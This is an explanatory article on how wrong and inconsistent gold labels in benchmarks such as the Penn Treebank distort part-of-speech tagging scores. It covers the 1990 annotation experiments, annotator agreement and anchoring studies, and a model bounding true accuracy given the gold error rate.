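# How label errors in benchmark test sets affect token accuracy and sentence accuracy

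## What tagging scores measure

A benchmark in language processing is a set of texts with answers given by people. Researchers run a system on the texts and publish the share of its answers that match the human ones. Some of the human answers are wrong, and others are arbitrary choices between good answers. Both limit how well a score measures a system. Researchers have measured this effect most fully in part-of-speech tagging, the task of labeling each word in a text with its grammatical class, such as noun or past-tense verb. Their main test material is the Penn Treebank.

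### A sentence and its tags

A treebank is a collection of sentences that people have annotated with part-of-speech tags and grammatical structure. Linguists draw this structure as a tree, with words grouped into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. A team at the University of Pennsylvania began the Penn Treebank in 1989. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes a corpus of over 4.5 million words of American English. *The Penn Treebank* (Taylor, Marcus and Santorini) reports that the team had tagged about 7 million words by the time the project ended in 1996. Most work on tagging uses one part of the corpus, financial news from the 1989 *Wall Street Journal*.

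The second sentence of that part reads "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V., the Dutch publishing group." It follows a sentence about Pierre Vinken's age and new post which, as Language Log's *The immortal Pierre Vinken* recounts, generations of researchers saw before any other. ÚFAL, the institute of formal and applied linguistics at Charles University in Prague, reproduces the sentence with the treebank's tags:

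| Token | Gold label | Meaning of the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. | NNP | proper noun, singular |
| Vinken | NNP | proper noun, singular |
| is | VBZ | verb, third person singular present |
| chairman | NN | common noun, singular or mass |
| of | IN | preposition or subordinating conjunction |
| Elsevier | NNP | proper noun, singular |
| N.V. | NNP | proper noun, singular |
| , | , | comma |
| the | DT | determiner |
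| Dutch | NNP | proper noun, singular |
| publishing | VBG | verb, gerund or present participle |
| group | NN | common noun, singular or mass |
| . | . | sentence-final punctuation |

Each row is a token, one unit of text that receives a label. A token is usually a word or a punctuation mark, but the treebank splits contractions, so "wasn't" becomes "was" and "n't". The Vinken sentence has 13 tokens, compared with an average of about 24 in the *Wall Street Journal*.

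The treebank has 36 part-of-speech tags and 12 more for punctuation and currency symbols. Annotators chose among them by following a manual, *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project* (Santorini, 1990). Many of its rules are conventions that another grammarian might have settled differently. For example, "yesterday" is always a noun, even where it works as an adverb, and "wool" in "wool sweater" is a noun even though it describes the sweater. A label is therefore correct or incorrect relative to the manual, so a tagger that labels "yesterday" as an adverb makes a mistake even when there are good grammatical reasons for that label.

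A token's gold label is the label in the benchmark that researchers treat as correct when they score a system. Gold labels can be wrong, because a program proposed a tag for each token and an annotator then read through the result and changed the tags that looked wrong.

Researchers divide the 25 numbered sections of the *Wall Street Journal* part by use. Tagger builders usually train on sections 00 to 18, where the program adjusts itself to match the gold labels as closely as it can. They compare versions of their tagger on the development sections, 19 to 21, and keep sections 22 to 24 for the final test, so that memorised sentences don't raise the score. The division varies with the task. Parser builders, whose programs work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, leave section 00 out of training, as Noah Smith points out in a comment at Language Log. The Vinken sentence is in section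 00, so it would not count towards a tagger's published score, but the scoring works the same way on any sentence.

### Counting by token and by sentence

Suppose a tagger labels "chairman" in the Vinken sentence as a proper noun but matches the gold label on every other token. Token accuracy is the share of tokens whose label matches the gold label, here 12 of 13, or 92%. Sentence accuracy is the share of sentences in which every token's label matches, so for this one sentence it is zero.

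Section 23, which is in the test part, contains the 8-token sentence "No, it wasn't Black Monday." If the tagger matches all 8 tokens, its token accuracy over this sentence and the Vinken sentence is 20 of 21, or 95%, and its sentence accuracy is 1 of 2, or 50%. One more mismatch in either sentence would lower token accuracy to 19 of 21. Sentence accuracy would stay at 50% if the new mismatch were in the Vinken sentence, which already had one, but would fall to zero if it were in the other sentence.

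Sentence accuracy gives a tagger with one mismatch in a 13-token sentence the same mark as a tagger with 13. This strictness can be appropriate because few people want tags for their own sake. The Penn Treebank project, for example, passed its tagged text on to a parser. A parser that receives a noun in place of a verb may build the wrong structure around it, so one wrong tag can spoil the whole sentence for someone who needs the parse.

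Token accuracy overstates a tagger's ability because many tokens are easy to tag. In the Vinken sentence, the comma and the full stop have their own tags, which no tagger is likely to miss, and "Mr.", "is", "of" and "the" are almost as easy. Without these six tokens, the tagger that mistagged "chairman" matches 6 of 7, or 86%, rather than 92%. Punctuation alone makes up 12% of the tokens in a different English treebank, according to Universal Dependencies' documentation page *PUNCT*.

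Words that can take only one tag are also easy to tag correctly. About 15% of distinct English word forms are ambiguous, but they include very common ones, so roughly 60% of the tokens in running text could take more than one tag. "Back", for example, can be an adjective, a noun, a verb or an adverb. Most of these tokens are still not difficult, because one tag is usually far more likely than the rest. The textbook chapter *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (2021) gives the example of "a", which could be the name of the letter but is nearly always a determiner.

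The same chapter describes a baseline that exploits this by giving each word the tag it had most often in the training text, regardless of the surrounding words. On sections 22 to 24, this baseline gets about 92% of tokens right. A tagger that scores 97% is therefore about five points above the baseline and three points below a perfect match. The easy tokens raise all taggers' scores by roughly the same amount, so they have little effect on a comparison between two taggers. But they mislead a reader who takes 97% to mean that few errors remain.

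### What a mismatch can mean

The scoring program compares the tagger's tag with the test set's label for each token and counts every mismatch as the tagger's error. That is fair for "chairman", which the tagger got wrong: the word is in lower case and names an office, so the right tag is NN.

The gold label for "Dutch" in "the Dutch publishing group" is NNP (proper noun), but it should be JJ (adjective). Santorini tells annotators that words for nations and languages are almost always adjectives when they stand before a noun, as in "Chinese cooking" and "Welsh poetry". Her exception is "an English sentence", where the word names the language and the phrase means a sentence of English. The exception does not apply here, because the phrase does not mean a group of Dutch. The capital letter does not justify NNP either, since capitalised words count as proper nouns when they form part of a name,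 and "publishing group" is a description. This is a gold error, a gold label that is wrong under the benchmark's own guidelines, and a tagger that correctly outputs JJ loses a point.

The right tag for "publishing" is harder to settle. The gold label is VBG, which fits if the phrase means a group that publishes, but a noun tag (NN) would fit if it means a group for publishing. Santorini discusses a close parallel, "anchoring devices", which can mean devices that anchor or devices for anchoring, and concludes that annotators should record both tags with a slash between them. Marcus and his co-authors explain that the slash was meant to spare annotators arbitrary decisions, and they list noun-or-gerund among the few pairs that came up regularly. The treebank gives only VBG in the Vinken sentence, so NN would count as an error even though both tags are defensible.

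Three imagined taggers, each of which departs from the gold labels at one token, therefore get the same score for quite different work. The third column below counts labels that are correct under the guidelines and accepts either tag for "publishing":

| The tagger's one mismatch | Matches with the gold labels | Correct labels | Source of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chairman" as NNP | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 | tagger's error |
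| "Dutch" as JJ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | gold error |
| "publishing" as NN | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | two defensible tags |

The tagger that fails on "chairman" has only 11 correct labels because it also repeats the treebank's mistake on "Dutch", which the scoring program counts as a success. All three taggers have a sentence accuracy of zero, including the one with no wrong labels. A system's observed accuracy (K) is the share of its labels that match the gold labels, while its true accuracy (x) is the share that are correct, whether or not they match. Publications report observed accuracy because computing true accuracy requires knowing which gold labels are wrong.

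Gold errors occur in the test part too. In "No, it wasn't Black Monday", the gold label of "No" is RB, an adverb. Santorini's guidelines treat "no" as an adverb in "no longer", a determiner in "no solution", and an interjection (UH) when it is the opposite of "yes", which it clearly is here. A tagger that follows the guidelines throughout this sentence is scored as getting 7 of 8 tokens right and the sentence wrong, while one that outputs RB for "No" and matches the other labels is scored as getting all 8 tokens and the sentence right, even if it chose RB by luck or learned it from similar errors in the training sections.

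Disagreement between annotators concerns two people's labels and can exist before there is any gold label. Researchers measure it by having several people label the same text independently. For each pair of annotators, Marcus and his co-authors divided the number of words on which the two differed by the number of words in the text. Inter-annotator agreement is how often people working independently choose the same label. When they differ, a project may use adjudication, a review in which someone decides which of the conflicting labels is right.

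Sometimes such a review finds a mistake. If one annotator labels "Dutch" JJ and another NNP, one of them is wrong under the guidelines. But the guidelines don't settle the tag for "publishing", so annotators can disagree about it without either making a mistake. The same can happen when the guidelines omit a case. In one text that Marcus and his co-authors used for an experiment, annotators made different choices for a placeholder symbol that stood in for chemical and other formulas, which no guideline covered. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, question whether annotation projects should try to limit disagreement at all.

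Two annotators can agree on a tag and both be wrong, as when both leave "Dutch" tagged as a proper noun. Marcus and his co-authors therefore also compared their annotators' work with a carefully corrected benchmark version of the texts. They ran the same comparison on PARTS, the program that proposed the treebank's earliest tags, and found mismatches on 9.6% of words. In a footnote, they warn readers not to treat this as the error rate of PARTS, because some of the mismatches arose from the somewhat different tagging conventions in the text the program had learned from. The same caution applies to published tagging scores, though they seldom come with such a warning.

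The gold error rate (C) is the share of gold labels that are wrong, counted per token unless another unit is named. Label noise includes both gold errors and inconsistent gold labels. Labels would be inconsistent if, for example, the treebank had "publishing" as VBG in one phrase and as NN in another of exactly the same kind. Each label could be defended alone, but a tagger would have no rule to learn for choosing between them and could match both only by chance.

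By 2011, good taggers matched about 97% of the gold labels in the test sections and matched every label in about 56% of sentences. People usually take these scores to mean that such a tagger mislabels about three tokens in every hundred and makes at least one error in nearly half of all sentences. But if a few per cent of the gold labels are themselves wrong, there could be about as many wrong gold labels as mismatches. The two scores would then not be enough to determine how often the tagger is wrong.

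## How wrong and inconsistent tags enter a treebank

The number of wrong gold labels depends on how people produced them. The builders of the Penn Treebank had people correct tags assigned by a program, and they tested this method at the start of the project. Most of the figures they obtained were near 3%, and the results later served as estimates of how well people can tag.

### Correcting a program's tags

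The Penn Treebank's first tagger, PARTS from AT&T Bell Labs, used tags close to those of the Brown Corpus, an older collection of about a million words of American English. PARTS mistagged 3–5% of words. Converting its tags to Penn tags added about four percentage points of error, because the Penn scheme makes distinctions that PARTS did not. For example, PARTS used the same tag for "up" in "run up a hill", where it is a preposition, and in "run up a bill", where it is a particle. As a result, annotators received text in which 7–9% of the tags were wrong, according to Marcus et al. (1993). Later taggers built around the Penn tags reduced this to 2–6%.

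An annotator read the tagged text on a screen, moved the cursor to any word with a wrong tag and typed the right one. One sample sentence in the article begins "Battle-tested industrial managers here always buck up nervous newcomers". The tagging program, PARTS, had labelled "Battle-tested" a proper noun, "buck" an infinitive and "up" a preposition. The annotator changed these to an adjective, a present-tense verb and a particle, changed one more tag later in the sentence, and left the other 29 as PARTS had proposed them. After a month's practice, annotators worked through more than 3,000 words an hour, or little more than a second per word.

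The editing software rejected any tag that was not on the Penn list, but it could not detect a valid tag on the wrong word. An annotator could miss a wrong proposed tag or replace a correct one, and nobody corrected most of the corpus a second time. For some literary texts and farming bulletins, two annotators corrected the tags in turn, and the team then resolved the differences. The team estimated the error rate in these texts at well under 1%, but they make up less than 4% of the corpus, and none comes from the *Wall Street Journal*.

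### The 1990 experiment

The team chose correcting tags over tagging by hand after comparing the two methods. *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English* (Marcus, Santorini and Magerman, 1990) describes four annotators, each with at least a year of graduate study in linguistics. Three have the same initials as the paper's authors, and one had designed the tagset. All four trained for fifteen hours on correcting and six on tagging by hand.

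The annotators worked on eight Brown Corpus texts of about 2,000 words each, two from each of four genres: government documents, natural science, science fiction and humorous novels. Each annotator first tagged four texts from scratch and then corrected the program's tags in the other four. To measure error, the team converted the Brown Corpus's own tags to Penn tags, corrected them by hand, and used the result as a benchmark. The guidelines didn't cover the placeholder symbol for formulas, which appeared many times in one of the corrected texts, so the team also calculated its averages without that text.

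| Average rate per word | Tagging by hand | Correcting | Correcting, without the formula text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators disagree | 7.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| An annotator departs from the benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Correcting the program's tags was also about twice as fast as tagging by hand, taking roughly 20 minutes per 1,000 words instead of 40. But the annotators did the correcting second, when they had had more practice, and most of their training had been in correcting. The texts they corrected may also have been easier, since the program's output differed from the benchmark on 7.8% of words there, compared with 9.6% in the texts they tagged by hand. These differences may explain some of the fall from 5.4% to 4.0%.

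The better-known 1993 article gives 3.4% where the 1990 report has 3.0%. It also presents 9.6% and 5.4% as the mismatch rates before and after correction, but in the 1990 report both rates are for texts that annotators tagged by hand. For the corrected texts, the rates are 7.8% before correction and 4.0% after, so the annotators' versions still had about half as many mismatches as the program's.

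### Agreement and accuracy

Disagreement between annotators is easier to measure than error because it requires no benchmark. It would also be enough to estimate error if annotators made their mistakes independently. Suppose two annotators each independently depart from the benchmark on a share *e* of tokens. They disagree when exactly one of them departs, which happens on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of tokens. They also disagree when both depart but choose different tags, which adds at most *e*².

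If two annotators departed from the benchmark independently, they would disagree on 10.2% to 10.5% of tokens when *e* is 5.4%, the rate for tagging by hand. The Penn annotators disagreed on 7.2%. When *e* is 3.0%, the rate for correcting with the formula text excluded, the expected disagreement is about 5.9%, but the Penn annotators disagreed on 3.5%. Their departures from the benchmark must therefore have fallen on the same tokens more often than they would by chance.

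A minimum for the overlap can be calculated from the same figures. When two annotators tagged by hand, their departures added up to 10.8% of the token count. Disagreements can account for at most 7.2 points of that, so at least 3.6 points came from tokens where both annotators departed. Each of these tokens counts twice, so they make up at least 1.8% of all tokens. That is a third of each annotator's departures and about six times as many as independent mistakes would give. For correcting, the same calculation gives at least 1.25% of tokens, or about two fifths of each annotator's departures.

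The annotators' departures from the benchmark may overlap because a difficult construction or shared training misled both people in the same way. In the correcting task, both also started from the same wrong tags proposed by the program. Some departures may even be correct, because where the benchmark has a wrong tag, any annotator who tags the word correctly departs from it. The experiment can't separate these causes, but the program's proposals can't be the only one, since the overlap also appeared when annotators tagged by hand.

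Estimating error rates from the disagreement rates alone, assuming independent mistakes, would have given 3.7% for tagging by hand and 1.8% for correcting. The measured rates were 5.4% and 3.0%, so agreement overstated accuracy here. Disagreement sets only a minimum on the error rate. Where a token has one right tag, at least one of two people who disagree must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. Disagreement sets no maximum because it doesn't reveal tokens where both people make the same mistake.

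### How 3% became a limit for taggers

The 1993 article estimates that about 3% of tags in the whole corpus are wrong, in line with the error rate for correcting tags in the experiment. The authors thought people could do better. They planned to retrain PARTS on the corpus and adjudicate wherever its output differed from the existing tags, to reduce the error rate to about 1%.

Several different quantities were near 3%: the disagreement between annotators, their error rate, the estimated error rate of the corpus and, before long, the mismatch rate of the best taggers. This made it easy to treat 97% as the human limit and conclude that taggers had reached it. Ratnaparkhi's 1996 paper, *A Maximum Entropy Model for Part-Of-Speech Tagging*, describes a tagger that scored 96.6%. He thought inconsistent tags would probably keep any program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* text from scoring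 much higher. Later taggers passed 97%, a gain of less than one point.

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), Berzak, Huang and colleagues measured human agreement on the *Wall Street Journal* text. Experienced student annotators tagged 300 sentences from section 23 without seeing any proposed tags. They agreed on 94.78% of tokens, and on 95.65% after other annotators independently reviewed each version. Because a leading tagger scored 97.24% on the test sections, Berzak and colleagues conclude that automatic tagging has surpassed human agreement.

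This comparison does not show that taggers are more accurate than people. The human figure excludes punctuation, which is easy to tag and which published tagging scores normally include. More importantly, two annotators can disagree on 4.35% of tokens even if each mistags only about 2.2%. A tagger also learns from hundreds of thousands of words tagged by the treebank's own annotators, so it can match their habits, including the bad ones, better than an outsider who follows the guidelines.

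Direct evidence also shows that 97% is not a fixed human limit. The Penn team estimated its own adjudicated texts at well above 99%. In other projects, annotators working independently agreed on 99.08% of tokens with a set of about 180 tags, and on 98.57% in German newspaper text with 54 tags. The Penn figure is what one annotator with 21 hours of training achieved in a single pass, using guidelines that were still new.

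### What experts disagree about

The two higher agreement figures come from *Definitional, personal, and mechanical constraints on part of speech annotation performance* (Babarczy, Carroll and Sampson, 2006), which examined whether the limit lies in the tagging scheme or in the people who apply it. The study used the 333-tag SUSANNE scheme, which Sampson had written. Babarczy and Sampson, who knew the scheme about as well as anyone, independently tagged about 6,000 words of letters, reports and other informal British writing, choosing from a menu of the tags that an electronic dictionary listed for each word.

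They gave identical tags to 97.4% of tokens. Agreement rose only to 98.5% when the authors merged the tags into 18 broad classes, so more than half of the disagreements were about a word's basic class. The authors then sorted all 183 disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator lacked information needed to apply the rule | 59 | 32.2% |
| One annotator misjudged or slipped | 53 | 29.0% |
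| Participle or adjective, participle or noun | 29 | 15.8% |
| Experimental set-up, such as words skipped by accident | 21 | 11.5% |
| The scheme was vague or inconsistent | 15 | 8.2% |
| The scheme needed a routine extension | 6 | 3.3% |

One slip was tagging "to" in "to Norman" as an infinitive marker. The missing information often concerned names, because the scheme classifies a name by its first bearer. For example, "Medau" in "Medau Society" is a surname because a man called Medau founded the exercise system, and an annotator has to know this to tag the word correctly. A vague rule caused the disagreement over "A.G.M." (annual general meeting), which one part of the manual treats as a code name and another as a common noun.

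Babarczy and colleagues conclude that people's ability to apply a scheme limits agreement more than the scheme's precision does. The low share for vagueness, 8%, depends partly on how they sorted the cases. They put words such as "training" and "swimming" in a separate category because they thought a better dictionary would probably settle them. Without that dictionary, the scheme leaves these words undecided too, and counting them as vague would raise the share to 24%. The Penn guidelines are also much less detailed than SUSANNE's, although they ask for fewer distinctions. The result still matters for the treebank, because in most of the 183 cases the rules required one particular tag and at least one expert missed it.

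### Whether the program's proposals sway annotators

When annotators build a treebank by correcting a tagger's output, they may tend to accept the tags already on the screen, a bias psychologists call anchoring. If they do, the treebank will keep some of the tagger's mistakes. This concern applies to the Penn Treebank, whose annotators accepted most tags by leaving them unchanged.

Babarczy and colleagues tested whether annotators accept an automatic tagger's mistakes by having one annotator correct the tagger's output while the other used the dictionary menu, then swapping their roles on a second text. Agreement fell from 98.0% to 96.3% on one text and 95.4% on the other. The researchers traced much of the drop to words such as "disturbing", which the tagger could label as an adjective although SUSANNE requires a participle. Without those cases, agreement was 98.1% and 97.3%, and they concluded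 that annotators resist a program's mistakes well.

That conclusion may not hold for the Penn Treebank. The cases that the authors set aside came from a mismatch between two tagging schemes, and converting PARTS tags created similar mismatches in the text that Penn annotators corrected. The test also measured only whether the two annotators agreed, so it would have missed any mistake they both made.

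Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, compared two annotators' tags with the gold labels in section 23. The annotators tagged 50 sentences by hand and later corrected automatic tags for the same sentences. When they corrected the output of a poor tagger (81.6% token accuracy), the better annotator's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 95.8%, while the weaker annotator's rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.2%. With a good tagger, the better annotator's accuracy hardly changed, and the weaker annotator's rose from 94.1% to 97.1%.

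The better annotator's accuracy fell by about a dozen tokens, which Fort and Sagot attribute to lapses of concentration. With the good tagger, this annotator's remaining errors became more systematic and followed the tagger's tendency to label past participles as adjectives. The weaker annotator's gain is hard to interpret because the good tagger had been trained on the Penn Treebank. Anyone who accepted its suggestions would match the treebank more often, even where the treebank was wrong.

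The clearest evidence comes from the other half of the study by Berzak and colleagues, which used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. The researchers made three sets of gold labels for the same sentences. For one set, a person tagged each sentence from scratch and another person reviewed the tags. For the other two, people reviewed the output of two automatic taggers, Turbo and Stanford. The reviewers did not know where the tags came from, and they had to mark each word as approved or corrected, a precaution against passive acceptance. The researchers then scored both taggers against all three sets:

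| Origin of the gold labels | Turbo's score | Stanford's score |
|---|---|---|
| Tags by a person, reviewed | 95.32% | 95.59% |
| Turbo's tags, reviewed | 97.62% | 96.64% |
| Stanford's tags, reviewed | 96.43% | 97.76% |

The two taggers score about the same against labels that people made from scratch. When the labels began as one tagger's output, that tagger scores higher than the other and has half as many mismatches as it does against the labels made from scratch. The other tagger also improves on its from-scratch score, because the two taggers assign many of the same tags where a person working from scratch would choose differently.

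To test whether the labels were also worse, the researchers asked another annotator to judge the tokens on which the sets differed, again without naming the sources. The person's tag was preferred to the one derived from Turbo in 64% of cases, and to the one derived from Stanford in 57%, which chance could explain. Where a reviewer had approved a tag that both taggers proposed, the judgments were almost evenly split. Anchoring can therefore raise a tagger's score even when the resulting tags are no worse than the alternatives.

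Anchoring probably affected the Penn Treebank too, but nobody can measure how much from the published corpus. The editing software originally kept the program's proposed tag beside each correction. The team removed these proposed tags before distribution, so users can't tell which ones an annotator changed.

### Differences between annotators

Ratnaparkhi found a different source of noise, inconsistency between annotators, while trying to improve his tagger. It often failed on common words such as "about" and "that", so he gave it extra information about their contexts. The tagger hardly improved, and on "about" it got worse. He then plotted the treebank's tags for "about" article by article. The word was usually tagged as a preposition or an adverb, but the balance between the two shifted abruptly at points where, according to a file on the treebank's CD-ROM, one annotator's articles ended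 and another's began. "Ago", "chief", "down", "executive", "off", "out", "up" and "yen" showed a similar pattern.

A tagger's input includes the words of an article but not the annotator's name, so the tagger cannot predict which annotator's habits apply. When Ratnaparkhi trained and tested his tagger only on articles tagged by a single annotator, its accuracy rose and the extra information helped more than before. The improvement was modest, which suggests that the annotator was not fully consistent either, or that the tagger still lacked useful information.

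*Handling noisy training and testing data* (Blaheta, 2002) sorts treebank errors by what it would take to repair them. A program can find and fix Type A errors without help. For example, in "started by the dealers", the guidelines for marking phrases require the logical subject label to go on "the dealers", but some annotators put it on "by the dealers". Their meaning is clear, so a simple rule can move the label.

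Type B errors also have a clear correction, but a person has to confirm it. Some follow a pattern that a program can search for. For example, "hit" in "a company hit hard by" is a past participle, but it can be mistagged as a past tense because the two forms are identical. Others are isolated slips, such as the verb "long" tagged as an adjective, and people find them only by examining a system's apparent mistakes one by one.

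Type C inconsistencies arise when the guidelines are unclear or don't cover a case, and annotators follow different habits. Blaheta's main example is "ago", which follows its noun phrase, whereas a preposition would precede it. In six sections of the *Wall Street Journal* text, including section 24 in the test part, annotators sometimes tagged "ago" as a preposition. In all the other sections, they always tagged it as an adverb. Types A and B are gold errors in the strict sense, but for Type C someone must first decide which tag is right.

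Blaheta also counted the causes of mismatches between the treebank and a program that labels the roles of phrases, such as subject or time. In section 24, the program alone was at fault in 44% of the mismatches he examined, and a faulty parse led to the program's mistake in another 20%. The treebank was definitely wrong in 18%, and 13% were Type C. In the remaining 6% or so, the guidelines did not clearly favour either label.

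## How a wrong gold tag changes token accuracy

A wrong gold label, like the one on "Dutch" in the Vinken sentence, can make a tagger's correct tag count as an error or its wrong tag count as correct. Padró and Màrquez (1998), in *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Taggers*, built a small model of these cases to find how far an observed score can be from a tagger's true accuracy.

### The model

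The model has four quantities, each a share between 0 and 1:

- C is the gold error rate.
- t is the tagger's accuracy on tokens whose gold label is right.
- u is the tagger's accuracy on tokens whose gold label is wrong.
- p is the chance that the tagger makes the same error as the gold label, given that both are wrong.

Together they divide all tokens into five groups. The last column below shows how many of 100,000 tokens fall in each group for an invented tagger with C = 0.03, t = 0.985, u = 0.5 and p = 0.8.

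| Gold label | Tagger's label | Scored as | Share of tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | match | (1 − C)t | 95,545 |
| right | wrong | mismatch | (1 − C)(1 − t) | 1,455 |
| wrong | right | mismatch | Cu | 1,500 |
| wrong | same wrong tag | match | C(1 − u)p | 1,200 |
| wrong | different wrong tag | mismatch | C(1 − u)(1 − p) | 300 |

Observed accuracy is the sum of the two groups that count as matches:

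K = (1 − C)t + C(1 − u)p

True accuracy is the sum of the two groups in which the tagger is right:

x = (1 − C)t + Cu

In the example, K is 96.7% and x is 97.0%. The two are close only because the program counts 1,500 correct tags as errors and 1,200 wrong tags as correct, and these mistakes nearly cancel out. The tagger was right on 46% of the 3,255 mismatches, so a researcher who used them to find the tagger's weaknesses would often find errors in the treebank instead.

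### When the score is too low and when it is too high

Subtracting one equation from the other removes t:

x − K = C[u − (1 − u)p]

The gap between true and observed accuracy therefore depends only on what the tagger does where the gold label is wrong. The score understates true accuracy exactly when u > (1 − u)p, that is, when the tagger gives the right tag for these tokens more often than it repeats the gold error. If the tagger makes a different error from the treebank, the gap doesn't change, because the program rightly counts the token as an error.

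With p at 0.8, the two sides balance when u is about 44%. Since p can't exceed 1, a score always understates the accuracy of a tagger that is right on more than half of the gold errors. The gap can't be larger than C in either direction. The next table keeps C at 3% and t at 98.5% and changes only the tagger's behaviour on the gold errors:

| Behaviour where the gold label is wrong | Observed accuracy (K) | True accuracy (x) |
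|---|---|---|
| Always right (u = 1) | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Right half the time (u = 0.5, p = 0.8) | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Rarely right (u = 0.2, p = 0.9) | 97.7% | 96.1% |
| Always repeats the gold error (u = 0, p = 1) | 98.5% | 95.5% |

A perfect tagger has t = 1 and u = 1, so its observed accuracy is 1 − C, or 97% here. A tagger that matched every gold label, including the wrong ones, would score 100%, although its true accuracy would be only 97%. Any score above 1 − C requires matching some wrong gold labels, because only a fraction 1 − C of the gold labels are correct.

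Tagging scores on the *Wall Street Journal* text have reached this region. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) cites a comparison of eight taggers that all scored between 97.10% and 97.33% on sections 22 to 24. If 3% of the gold labels in those sections are wrong, a perfect tagger would score 97%, below all eight, and the best of them must have repeated gold errors on at least 0.33% of tokens, or about 430 tokens in a test set of 130,000. But the Penn team's estimate of 3% was for the whole corpus. The test sections may have few enough errors that the taggers could have reached these scores without repeating any.

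The ceiling that label errors put on measured accuracy matters less when a system scores far below it. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a program that detects when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. The paper estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct, based on 197 clips that one listener checked. The best model scored 86.13%, about 11 points below that ceiling, but label errors could still make its score wrong by up to 2.9 points.

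Label errors can make the measured accuracy of a very good system almost uninformative. Cormack and Kołcz found in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from users' feedback contain more errors than the best spam filters make. Suppose 6% of such labels are wrong and a filter errs on 0.5% of messages. Its observed error rate would be between 5.5% and 6.5%, depending on how many of its errors coincide with wrong labels. A perfect filter would have an observed error rate of 6%, which might be higher than the original filter's.

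The limit of C applies to accuracy over all items. Accuracy on a single class can be off by more, because mislabelled items from a common class can make up a large share of the items labelled as a rare one. *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data* examines maps made from satellite images. In one set of scenarios, 10% of the reference labels were wrong. Producer's accuracy (the share of places truly in a class that the map assigns to that class) was 18.5% too low when the errors in the map and the reference were independent, and 12.3% too high when they were correlated.

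### How wide the range is

Researchers know K and may have an estimate of C, but they seldom know t, u or p. Padró and Màrquez asked which true accuracies are possible given K and C alone. They range from K − C, if the tagger repeats every gold error, to K + C, if it is right on every gold error.

In their example, a tagger matched 93% of the gold labels on ambiguous words (those that can take more than one tag) in a corpus with a gold error rate of 3%. Its true accuracy on these words could be anywhere from 90% to 96%. When the measured accuracy K is above 1 − C, where C is the gold error rate, the upper limit is lower than K + C, because the tagger must have repeated some gold errors to score so high. If C is 3%, for example, a tagger that scores 97.3% can have a true accuracy of at most 99.7%.

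The ends of these ranges require extreme taggers, so Padró and Màrquez also looked for reasonable limits. Ambiguous words in their *Wall Street Journal* text had 2.5 possible tags on average. A tagger that chose at random where the gold label was wrong would be right 1/2.5 of the time, or 40%, which they took as the lowest reasonable value of u. For the highest they took t, because a tagger is unlikely to do better on mislabelled tokens than on the rest. When both labels are wrong, the tagger has on average 1.5 wrong tags to choose from, so p should be at least 1/1.5, or 67%. (One column of results in the paper carries the label p = 0.4, but its figures are the ones that 0.67 gives.)

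For a tagger with an observed accuracy of 92.82% on ambiguous words, these assumptions narrow the range of possible true accuracy from 89.8–95.8% to 92.2–95.6%. Most of the remaining range is above the observed score, largely because of the lower limit on u. A tagger that chooses at random is as likely to pick the correct tag as the treebank's wrong one, so gold errors don't bias its score on average. By assuming that taggers do no worse than chance on mistagged tokens, Padró and Màrquez nearly ruled out observed scores that are much too high. But a tagger that has learned the treebank's mistakes does worse than chance on those tokens, so the assumption doesn't hold for it.

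### Random and systematic gold errors

A tagger can learn a gold error only if the error follows a pattern. Padró and Màrquez found "chief executive officer" in the *Wall Street Journal* text with "chief" tagged as a noun and "executive" as an adjective in one sentence, and with the tags reversed in another. They also found "married" tagged as an adjective in "married women" but "requested" as a participle in "the requested information", though no difference in structure justifies the different tags. If such choices are random, a tagger can't predict which tag the test set will contain.

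When errors are purely random, the tagger learns the more common tag, which is usually the right one. It is then about as accurate on tokens with wrong gold labels as on other tokens, so u is close to t. It also has no particular tendency to choose the treebank's wrong tag. As a result, its score is too low by nearly the whole gold error rate.

Systematic errors put the same wrong tag on the same kind of word in the same kind of context. A tagger trained on text with such an error learns to repeat it. If the test text contains the same error, the tagger's wrong tag is counted as correct, so u falls and p rises. This is likely with the usual division of the *Wall Street Journal* text, since the training and test sections come from one project with the same annotators, guidelines and tools. A tagger trained on other text would not have learned these errors, so its u would stay near t.

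Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed both effects in a simulation, where they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one of five labels and a feature that partly predicted the label. They then corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator, trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored the network against both the corrupted labels and the true ones.

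When the simulated annotator made random mistakes, the network's observed accuracy was lower than its true accuracy. The network did not learn the mistakes in training because they had no pattern, and it then lost points in the test for correct answers. When the annotator instead overused the least common label, the network learned to overuse it too. With enough of these errors, its observed accuracy was higher than its true accuracy.

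The amount of error needed for this reversal depended on how well the feature predicted the label. Reidsma and Carletta measured label quality by kappa, a statistic that is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Many researchers accept data with a kappa of 0.8 and tolerate 0.67. When the feature was a very strong predictor, scores became too high only if kappa was below about 0.55. When it was a weak predictor, scores could be too high even with a kappa above 0.8, because a network with little real pattern to learn gains relatively more from the annotator's habit.

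Real gold errors are a mixture, but several findings suggest that many are learnable. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that human label errors correlate with the text, so models may learn them in training. The annotator habits that Ratnaparkhi found in the treebank are also patterns, although a tagger has no information about who annotated an article. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman expect errors to cluster on difficult kinds of items, and cite an experiment in which a classifier agreed much more with the annotator whose labels it was trained on than with another.

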